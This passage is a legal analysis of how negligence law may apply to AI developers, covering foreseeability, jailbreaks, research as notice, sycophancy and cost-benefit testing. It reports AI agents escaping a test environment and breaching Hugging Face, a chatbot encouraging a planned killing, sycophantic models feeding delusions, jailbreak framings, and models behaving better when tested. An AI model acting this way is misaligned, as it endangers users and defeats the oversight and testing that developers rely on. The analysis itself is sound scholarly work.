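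The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants courts deciding proximate cause to ask whether the developer could have anticipated the general risk. But Weil doubts that negligence can deal with behavior that science cannot yet predict or prevent, because a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil therefore favors strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model at all can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same rule to a developer that releases a model whose remaining risks are too great.

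Developers do not seem to be relying on unpredictability as a defense. Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits over a model's dangerous behavior in which the developer had argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The defendants instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

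This is probably the wiser defense. A company that says it could not predict or control its own model invites the question of why it released the model, and Ramakrishnan thinks that saying so could even expose the company to punitive damages. But OpenAI's defense will make it hard to deny that harm to users' mental health was foreseeable, because the company has said that it tested for such harm.

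### The case for a narrower test

Courts have good reasons not to describe every harm in the broadest terms. People can take precautions only against dangers they can anticipate, so it seems unfair to make them pay for the rest. The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries would be unreasonably burdensome and unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that an easier duty test only moves foreseeability to the later stages, where defendants can still rely on it. Abungu finds the point about precautions more persuasive, but argues that the easier test would also help injured people get compensation and might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

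Courts also have to limit how far liability extends, because the consequences of any act continue indefinitely. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad Co.* (1866), the court held that someone who carelessly starts a fire is liable for its natural and ordinary results but not for more distant ones. The effects of a chatbot's bad advice can spread similarly, from the user to an employer, the employer's customers and their families. If courts accepted "harm from wrong advice" as a specific enough description of the foreseeable harm, the developer could be liable to all of them.

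Ramakrishnan worries mainly about open-ended liability. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee most of the ways people might abuse it, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. Partly for this reason, courts have refused to hold the makers of sound components liable when other companies build defective products with them. Too much liability could also make models less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm might train its model to refuse ordinary questions about medicines. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many such claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty, but Abungu wants to restrict their power to do this.

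Ramakrishnan and Abungu may disagree less than they appear to, because Ramakrishnan's examples mostly concern misuse and Abungu's main examples concern malfunction. A broad duty is easier to justify for malfunctions, because a developer can observe what its own agent does in a test but cannot list everything that millions of people might do with it.

### When a user misuses the system

Defendants often argue that another person's deliberate act was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves them of liability. In general, a later act does not excuse the defendant if it was foreseeable, especially if the defendant should have been guarding against it. For example, a hotel that carelessly leaves its guests' doors unlocked is not excused because a burglar committed the theft.

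No court seems to have applied this rule yet to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A user might, for example, present a harmful request as fiction or claim to be running an authorized safety test. Ramakrishnan cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses in every system it tested. For some kinds of request, though, the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to jailbreak. Leading developers have also publicly promised to red-team their models for misuse, so they could hardly claim that jailbreaks in general surprised them.

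A developer could still be surprised by a particular jailbreak. If a teenager gets past a refusal by saying that the question is for a story, a court would probably call that foreseeable, since it is one of the first things a red team should try. The developer has a much better argument that responsibility passed to the attackers if they were experts who spent weeks inventing a new kind of attack. Its position is weaker if it published the model for anyone to download, because it should know that people with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards altogether. The jury would then have to decide whether the benefits of publishing the model justified that risk.

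Crimes raise another problem, because a model's help may be quite ordinary. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer could foresee that some student would eventually do this, but holding the developer liable would discourage it from offering a good teacher to everyone else. Courts have similarly held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly. In such cases, courts limit liability as a matter of policy, even when they accept that the harm was somewhat foreseeable.

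The situation is different if the user announces the crime and the model encourages it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police later arrested Chail in the grounds of a royal residence, armed with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

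The court was sentencing Chail and did not consider whether Replika's developer was liable. But after that case, developers would find it hard to argue that such a conversation was unimaginable. That may help the plaintiff in the Florida State University suit. Krook also proposes making it a crime for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. Even if legislatures passed such a law, a user's guilt would not automatically clear the developer, because two parties can be liable for the same injury.

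### What California's section 1714.46 bars

Developers might also try to blame the AI itself as an independent wrongdoer, the way the hotel tried to blame the burglar. California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred this defense since January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

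The section leaves other defenses in place. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and it can argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else, such as the deployer or the user, was partly at fault. The section does not make developers strictly liable, and a plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove every element of the claim.

A developer cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but apparently it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts may find it difficult to keep these arguments apart, because much of the same evidence would support both. Judges will probably have to tell jurors that they can consider an agent's unpredictability when deciding what the developer should have expected, but not as an excuse in itself.

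LASST relies on this section in its suit over the Hugging Face incident, but the dates in its complaint may matter more for foreseeability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet from OpenAI's supposedly sealed test environment by May 26, and that they took control of a software tool inside that environment on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

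If those dates are right, OpenAI could still argue in a negligence case that it did not expect the agents to use leaked passwords and a malicious data set against Hugging Face, but it would find it much harder to argue that it did not expect them to get out again.

### The effect of hindsight

Juries are supposed to consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, which is difficult once the harm has happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this problem in a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. One group of participants, in a mock administrative hearing, decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group, in a mock trial, considered similar evidence after learning that a flood had damaged a riverside property, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the same precaution.

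Twenty-four percent of the first group thought the city should take the precaution, but 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial version with instructions designed to counteract hindsight. The instructions made no significant difference.

One experiment about a flood cannot show how large the effect would be in an AI trial, but the effect could well be large. Jurors in a chatbot case may read the exact conversation that came before a death, and it will seem obvious that somebody should have tested for that failure. Before release, the developer had to choose which of hundreds of possible failures to test for, most of which never hurt anyone. This is a serious problem for Abungu's reform, which would send more cases to juries and relies on them to protect careful developers. Abungu says only that courts want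 to avoid hindsight bias, and the third group's results suggest that a warning from the judge may not be enough.

Documents written before the harm, such as a developer's list of risks, its test plans and its employees' objections, offer better protection against hindsight because they show what people thought was likely at the time. If a developer listed sycophancy as a major risk but never tested for it, the jury can find harm from sycophancy foreseeable without relying on hindsight. A developer that made a thorough list and reasonably left out a very unusual failure has good evidence that the failure was hard to foresee. If a developer made no list, jurors will have to imagine what a careful company would have listed, already knowing what went wrong.

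## When published research puts a developer on notice

A developer may omit a failure from its list of risks because nobody at the company had read the research describing it. Courts seldom accept this excuse, because a company can be liable for risks it should have known about. The law treats the company as knowing of those risks, which is called constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge means that people at the company knew of a risk, and plaintiffs usually prove it with emails, test results or testimony. According to the law review article *Who Knew?*, a failure-to-warn claim in all but a handful of states can succeed only if the hazard was known or knowable when the company made the product.

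Either kind of knowledge can support a claim for compensation, but a plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California must show that the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Carelessly failing to read a paper would not be enough.

### *Borel* and the duty to follow the science

The classic decision on constructive knowledge is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under Texas law. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and a form of lung cancer, and died before his case against the manufacturers reached trial. The jury found for his side, and the manufacturers appealed, arguing that the danger was not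 foreseeable until about 1968.

The research made that hard to believe. A doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, other reports covered insulation workers by 1934, and an expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos had appeared before 1935. A 1945 survey of Navy shipyards did find only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers surveyed had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. The court also noted that even this survey recommended ventilation and respirators.

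The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. The manufacturer must therefore at least keep up with scientific discoveries, and courts will presume that it knows about them. It must also test its own product, with research that matches the danger, and may not wait for others to warn of that danger. None of the manufacturers in the case had ever tested how their products affected the people who installed them.

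The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule in its 1998 Restatement on product liability. Under comment m to section 2, a seller is responsible for reasonable testing before marketing a product and is treated as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. The seller is not liable for unforeseeable risks. For products such as new drugs, the plaintiff must prove that manufacturers in the field knew or should have known of the risk.

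A developer can have constructive knowledge of a failure that nobody has published. Published research still helps determine which tests were reasonable. No developer can test for everything, but a developer will find it harder to defend leaving out a test for a failure that several research groups have described.

### One early study or a settled body of evidence

Three lawsuits over deaths involving tasers show how differently courts can treat research that is still developing. In August 2004, police in California shocked Michael Rosa repeatedly while arresting him, and he died soon afterward. He had taken methamphetamine, and his death was later linked to metabolic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the body that makes cardiac arrest more likely. His family argued that Taser should have warned police that repeated shocks could cause fatal acidosis. They relied mainly on four studies, which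 the court examined one at a time in the Ninth Circuit's *Rosa v. Taser International* (2012):

- A 1966 study found that acidosis made dangerous heart rhythms more likely. It had nothing to do with tasers, and its authors warned against applying the result to humans.
- A 1999 study described five cardiac arrests in people under restraint. None involved a taser, and the researchers had measured lactate, an indicator of acidosis, in only one.
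- A 2001 article in *The Lancet* suggested that tasers might affect the body's acid balance, but its authors did not test the idea.
- A 1999 report for the Defense Department said that deaths after taser use "may be due to acidosis." It used a small data set and did not become public until after Rosa died.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Taser without a trial. The Supreme Court of California had held in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996) that drug makers must warn of risks that are known or reasonably scientifically knowable. The Ninth Circuit agreed that a manufacturer can't escape liability by ignoring the scientific literature, but it did not accept that every risk modern technology could uncover is "knowable." It relied on *Finn v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1984), a California case in which a child suffered damaged eyesight after taking a drug. The parents had found a report of one similar case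 from five years earlier. The Supreme Court of California said that a single report may not require a warning, because too many speculative warnings would weaken the important ones.

The study that best supports the Rosa family's case was first presented at a conference a few months after his death. The same claim might have gone differently for a victim harmed after the study was presented.

Darryl Turner, a 17-year-old, died in March 2008 after a police officer in North Carolina fired a taser at his chest. By then Taser had received two studies, one of which it had funded. Both found that the same model of taser could disturb the heart's rhythm and that avoiding the chest reduced the danger. Taser kept telling police that the device did not affect heart rhythm, and its training materials showed officers aiming at the chest. In *Fontenot v. Taser International* (2013), the Fourth Circuit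 upheld a jury's finding that Taser was liable but ordered a new trial on the amount of damages.

The main arguments on appeal in *Fontenot* concerned other issues, such as whether the officer would have acted differently if Taser had warned him, so the decision does not establish that two studies are always enough. But unlike the Rosa family's studies, these two tested the product itself, had been read by the company, and suggested a precaution that cost almost nothing.

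A third court reached the opposite result on similar facts. Robert Mitchell died in Michigan in April 2009 after an officer shot two taser darts into his chest. In *Mitchell v. City of Warren* (2015), the Sixth Circuit ruled for Taser without a trial. The court refused to treat studies showing that a product could possibly cause an injury as proof that it probably did, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Stunning Result Sixth Circuit Finds No Duty to Warn for Taser*. The court also decided that Michigan law did not require Taser to warn about risks that emerged after it sold the weapon.

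That last point may help chatbot developers less than it helped Taser. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or add a warning the day after a paper appears, so there is no date of sale after which its duty could end. A developer that publishes a model for download is more like Taser, because it can't recall the copies. But the Ninth Circuit noted in *Rosa* that California negligence law can require a warning about a risk discovered after sale.

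When experts disagree, a court may look for a neutral summary of the evidence. Yeary (2025), a lawyer writing on a blog for drug and device makers, describes a recent ruling that there was no duty to warn of a specific health concern while the science remained highly uncertain. The judge relied on reviews by federal regulators and independent medical bodies instead of trying to settle the parties' dispute about the research. Far fewer such reviews exist for AI, so judges in AI cases will probably have to choose between the parties' experts more often.

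### What a court would weigh in an AI paper

No court appears to have decided whether an AI safety paper put a developer on notice. The asbestos and taser cases suggest what a judge or jury would consider.

Peer review would probably matter less than it does in medicine. AI researchers often post a preprint, a paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed yet, and others read and build on it months before a journal or conference accepts it. If experts in the field treat a preprint as worth knowing about, a developer with expert knowledge should know about it too. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), about a drug that discolored a child's teeth, New Jersey's highest court asked what knowledge was "reasonably obtainable or available," and a free preprint is both. The European Union's test also depends on whether knowledge was accessible. Peer review doesn't guarantee notice either, since the Ninth Circuit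 described the studies in *Rosa* as peer-reviewed and still found them too weak.

Replication is a better guide, because a result that several groups have reproduced is harder to dismiss as a fluke. Repeating an AI experiment can take days rather than the years a medical study needs, so a developer that hears of an alarming result can often repeat the experiment on its own model. If the failure appears, the developer has actual knowledge of it. Otherwise, the developer has a good reason to focus on other risks.

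A plaintiff's best evidence is a paper that tested the defendant's own model. The Ninth Circuit gave little weight to studies that did not involve tasers, and a developer would argue that a paper about a small university model deserves little weight too. That argument is weaker if the failure results from a training method that most developers use. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the version in a paper may no longer be on sale when someone gets hurt. If that alone were a defense, hardly any paper could count as notice.

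The severity of a harm affects what a company must do about the risk more than it affects whether the company knew of it. In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit cited an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to about one person in a million. The manufacturer still had to warn people because the harm was so serious. By the same logic, a developer should investigate weak evidence that its chatbot encourages suicide before strong evidence that it gets dates wrong.

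Finally, a court would ask whether the researchers had published a usable test. If they had released their questions and code, the developer would have trouble arguing that no workable test existed, and running theirs might cost very little. The developer could still argue that the test measured something too different from what happened to the plaintiff.

### Complaints, regulators and the developer's own research

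A developer can also learn about a failure from its users. In Edelson PC's *Complaint, Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons," and OpenAI restored it the next day. Doe reported him to OpenAI on November 13. She alleges that a support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but that OpenAI did nothing further. Police arrested the man in January 2026.

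If those allegations are true, OpenAI had actual notice about one user. One report is weak evidence of how often the model behaves that way, but many similar reports could show a recurring type of misbehavior that the developer should test for. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges something closer to this, that after May 2024 OpenAI's internal reports and test data showed a sharp rise in conversations involving self-harm and psychotic episodes. They allege this "on information and belief," which usually means that they expect to find evidence for it but don't have it yet.

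Warnings from regulators should carry more weight, because a company can't easily claim to have missed them. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how such a warning might matter. In April 2019, a driver in Florida bent to look for his dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend. Two years earlier, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. We can't tell from the verdict how much weight, if any, the jury gave to that recommendation.

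According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pretrial opinion also mentioned a 2016 commercial in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." A company that advertises a system this way has reason to expect that drivers will stop paying attention.

The jury awarded $243 million in August 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The case was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026),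 and there does not appear to have been a ruling since. Lawyers should be careful about relying on the verdict until the appeals court rules.

A developer's own research gives it the clearest notice. Taser could not say it had missed a study it had paid for, and the same would be true of an AI developer whose own system card described a weakness. This gives companies an awkward reason to publish less.

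### Sycophancy from 2022 to 2025

Sycophancy is a good test of these ideas because researchers had described it well before most of the current lawsuits. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a language model to write large numbers of test questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that larger models more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. This gave OpenAI fairly weak notice, because most of the early tests only had an invented user announce an opinion before asking a question, and the same kind of test found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. It did find some in two models that had received further training.

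Sharma, Tong and colleagues published a much stronger paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in October 2023. They tested five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent, although GPT-4 resisted this better than the others.

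Sharma and colleagues also suggested that sycophancy may arise because developers often train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training on such ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, although in their experiments it increased some forms and reduced others.

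This paper meets most of the criteria for notice. It appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2024, covered OpenAI's models, found the same behavior across several companies and came with free code and data. It is weakest on severity, because its tests covered trivia, mathematics and poetry and did not include users who were delusional or suicidal. OpenAI could argue that going from a wrong answer about rice production to a death requires the kind of inference that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Rosa*. The plaintiffs could reply that an expert could see, without another study, that a model that gives in to a user about rice might also give in to one who believes he is being watched. I expect a jury would find the plaintiffs' argument more natural, but a judge who follows *Rosa* closely might not let the jury hear it.

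The dates matter because each plaintiff can rely only on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, in time to prevent the harm:

- **February 2024:** Sewell Setzer III died after using Character.AI. Both papers were already public, but neither had tested that app.
- **May 13, 2024:** OpenAI released GPT-4o.
- **April 11, 2025:** Adam Raine died.
- **April 17, 2025:** The Florida State University shooting took place.
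- **April 24 and 25, 2025:** OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.
- **April 28, 2025:** OpenAI began withdrawing the update.
- **May 2, 2025:** OpenAI explained publicly what its tests had missed.
- **November 2025 to January 2026:** Jane Doe reported her stalker to OpenAI, and his threats continued until his arrest.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. Sharma and colleagues had described a similar mechanism. The update did well in automated tests, and most people who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy and did not yet include the company's research on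 emotional reliance. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* treats these admissions as signs that OpenAI released the update too early.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it can't have contributed to his death. OpenAI could use its explanation of the update as a defense, because it said that another training signal had been keeping sycophancy in check until then. But OpenAI also wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while." If those discussions began before April 2025, the Raines may be able to prove actual knowledge without relying on academic papers. The people harmed in the Florida shooting, six days after Adam's death, could make the same argument.

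Doe can show notice most easily. Her stalker's harassment seems to have started around the time of the update, but most of what she describes came after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could be a mental health risk. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice less often a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That may help OpenAI defend the tests it ran in May 2024, but not those it ran after May 2025.

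The dates also affect what evidence a jury can see. In *Rosa*, the court would not consider a warning about acidosis that Taser had added in 2009, because a federal rule generally prevents plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove earlier fault. OpenAI could use California's version of the rule to try to keep its new sycophancy tests out of the Raines' case, but the state's courts do not apply it to strict liability claims, and it may not cover an admission about what the company had discussed in the past. The rule matters little in Doe's case, because OpenAI announced the new tests before most of her injuries.

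Future defendants will find it harder to plead ignorance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes newer tests of how quickly a model gives in over a long conversation and how much it flatters a user's self-image. The long-conversation test dates from 2025, so OpenAI has some support for arguing that public tests in May 2024 did not yet cover long conversations well.

### Whether thousands of papers can all be notice

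Researchers publish thousands of AI papers every year, describing far more failures than any company could investigate. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer can search those papers for one that happened to predict it. *State-of-the-Art Legal Defenses and Shifty Paradigms*, an essay sympathetic to defendants, adds that the expert standard does not specify which expert counts when experts disagree. If every paper counted as notice, developers would effectively be liable for every failure that researchers had described.

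The best reply is that a paper can justify running a test without justifying a warning. The courts in *Finn* and *Rosa* worried that too many warnings would cause people to ignore the important ones. An extra test is a burden on the developer, but it does not distract users. A developer could therefore read an early paper, spend an afternoon running the published test on its own model, and use the result to decide what to do. *Borel* and comment m support this approach because both treat testing as a separate duty. *Rosa* weighs against it, since the family argued for a broader duty to test under strict liability and lost. The argument is probably stronger in a negligence claim, where the jury can weigh the small burden of a test against the danger.

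Keeping up with the literature is also easier for an AI developer than it was for an asbestos company. The developer employs many of the field's experts and can use its own models to search new papers for serious failures that affect systems like its own. It would still miss some, but reasonable care does not require it to catch them all. A developer has probably acted reasonably if it sets aside a single preprint that reports a rare failure in a small university model and provides no test for it, and records why. Sycophancy was never that obscure, since OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it by May 2025.

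## How much testing reasonable care requires

A developer who knows about a risk does not have to run every test that might detect it. Tests cost money and delay products, and many find nothing. To decide whether skipping a test was careless, a jury has to compare the expense and delay it would have caused with the harm it could have prevented. The best-known version of that comparison comes from United States v. Carroll Towing, a 1947 case about a barge.

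### The Hand formula

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted its ropes while moving other boats, and soon afterward the *Anna C* and five other barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank. Two tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before.

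In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame because its attendant was away. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < PL, meaning that the burden of the precaution is less than the gravity of the injury multiplied by its probability.

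Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, because the wartime harbor was crowded and crews were hurrying. He did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison." The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The bargee's job was like a test. Hand thought the tug's crew would have ignored a bargee's protest about the ropes, so having one aboard would not have stopped the barge from breaking loose. But a bargee would have gone below, found the hole and called for the pumps. An evaluation also prevents harm only if it finds a flaw and someone then fixes it, and the simple formula leaves out both conditions.

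### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new chatbot for a tendency to encourage suicidal users. The figures here are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the chatbot has the flaw | 10% |
| s | Chance that the test detects the flaw if it exists | 60% |
| H | Expected harm if the developer releases the flawed chatbot | $50 million |
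| m | Cost of fixing the chatbot | $2 million |
| f | Chance of a false alarm if the flaw does not exist | 5% |
| C | Cost of the test | $0.5 million |

If the test finds a real flaw, the developer pays for the fix and avoids the harm, a gain of H − m. The chance of this is p·s. If the chatbot has no flaw but the test raises a false alarm, the developer spends m for nothing, and the chance of that is (1 − p)·f. If the test misses a real flaw, the harm is the same as it would have been without the test. The test is therefore worth running when:

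p·s·(H − m) − (1 − p)·f·m > C

With these figures, the test has a 6 percent chance of a $48 million gain, for an expected gain of $2.88 million. Subtracting the average $90,000 cost of false alarms leaves an expected benefit of $2.79 million, more than five times the cost of the test. A developer that skipped the test would have trouble defending the decision.

The test would still break even with only about a 2 percent chance of the flaw, so jurors who disagree about whether the chance was 5 percent or 20 percent can still agree that the developer should have run it. If the chance was 10 percent, the test would pay for itself even if it caught only about one flaw in eight. A test made up of single questions might catch fewer than that when the failure appears only in long conversations, which is roughly the Raines' complaint about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

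A developer can use the same arithmetic to estimate when to stop testing. If the chatbot passes the first test, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. A second test of the same quality would still be worth about $1.2 million. If the chatbot passes that too, the chance falls to 1.9 percent and a third test would be worth about $460,000, slightly less than it costs. On these figures, reasonable care requires two tests. This assumes that the second test is just as likely to catch the flaw when the first has missed it, so repeating the same questions would not count. A developer might instead follow automated red teaming with a trial involving people.

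The calculation can also favor the developer. A fix may cost far more than $2 million if it delays a launch or makes the chatbot refuse harmless questions about medicines. If the fix costs $20 million and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, false alarms cancel out the benefit of the first test. The developer could usually avoid this by checking an alarm before acting on it, but checking also costs money.

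The formula assumes that the developer would act on a bad result. A developer that would have ignored a bad result should not be able to argue that the test was therefore pointless, because a reasonable company would have acted on that result.

### The inputs nobody can estimate well

The developer can estimate the cost of the test fairly accurately, and it has some idea of what a fix would cost. It can measure the false alarm rate by investigating alarms and counting how many were wrong. The other three inputs are much harder to estimate.

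No public record shows how many past models had a particular flaw at release, so any estimate of p is partly a guess. The developer's experience with its own earlier models is probably the best evidence. To estimate s, researchers can train a known flaw into a copy of the model and see whether the test catches it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it, which lowers the detection rate by an unknown amount.

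The expected harm is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often very rare events occur among a very large number of users. Suppose 100 million people will use the chatbot and a court values each death at $10 million. If the flaw causes one death for every 20 million users, the expected harm is $50 million. If it causes one for every 2 million, the harm is $500 million, and the test is worth running even if the chance of the flaw is only 0.2 percent. Nobody could reliably tell those two death rates apart before release.

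Government guidance does not settle how much testing is reasonable. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risks, as the law professor Bryan Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024).

Juries will therefore rarely be able to calculate an answer, but the formula still helps identify what the two sides disagree about. If the developer says the test would have missed the flaw, the dispute is about s, and testing experts can help. If the developer says almost nobody would have been hurt, the dispute is about H, and usage records and complaints are better evidence.

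### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Jurors who cannot do the calculation can look at what other companies did. If most developers run a test, it is probably affordable and worth running. If none do, the plaintiff has to explain why they were all wrong. Hand had ruled on whether a whole industry could be negligent 15 years before he decided *Carroll Towing*.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, which the tugs could have received by radio. The captains had their own radios aboard, but the sets were not working, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised them. Four other tows took shelter that day, and those of their captains who testified had received a forecast. The captain of the *Montrose*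 said he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the evening report.

Most tugs in the coastal trade did not carry company radios, and only one line supplied them. Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) still held the owner liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts "must in the end say what is required."

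People often cite the case as one in which a court condemned an entire industry, but Hand also gave a narrower reason, which was that there was no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and others did not. Since some owners had thought a radio necessary, he was willing to say "that they were right, and the others too slack." He also relied on the facts that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that tugs pulling long strings of heavy barges especially needed a warning.

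That narrower reason could be powerful against an AI developer, because a plaintiff might need to find only one or two competitors that ran the missing test, provided it was cheap and worked. The argument would be stronger for a published test with free code than for an experimental method that only one laboratory knows how to use. The radios in Hand's case were also new, but anyone could buy one. Choi thinks the reasonable developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice.

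### What is customary in AI

The clearest custom among the largest developers is to write a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When California passed *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in 2025, its legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice," but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. A plaintiff could use the finding about best practice against a large developer that had no framework, although having a framework is only weak evidence of how well a company tests.

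Outside red teaming is less settled. Several developers give independent groups access to their models before release, but the length of access and the testers' freedom vary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers hire outside auditors every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement from the final law, so a plaintiff would struggle to argue that annual audits were already standard.

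NIST's framework is the best-known US guidance, but it does little to help a plaintiff prove that a developer left out a test. Choi points out that it lists broad principles, such as safety, fairness and privacy, and leaves the choice of measurements and acceptable levels to "human judgment." A developer could follow it conscientiously without running the test the plaintiff has in mind.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to evaluate those models for severe risks and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Most of the leading US developers signed, but Meta refused. An American court would not have to follow the code, but a plaintiff could use it to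 show that a kind of evaluation was practical, especially against a company that had promised to carry it out.

These sources mostly concern catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. They are much less useful to a family whose son died after months of conversation with a chatbot. Developers had little custom of testing for that kind of harm in April 2025, when even OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. If several developers now run such tests before every release, a developer that still omits them is in much the same position as the tug owner. Plaintiffs will need evidence from inside those companies to prove that they run the tests, because public system cards do not always show which tests a company used to decide whether to release a model.

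### Whether breaking SB 53 or the RAISE Act would prove negligence

A legislature can decide part of what reasonable care requires by passing a law. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a defendant breaks a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm the defendant caused, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Lawyers call the conclusive version negligence per se. Speed limits are the usual example of such a law.

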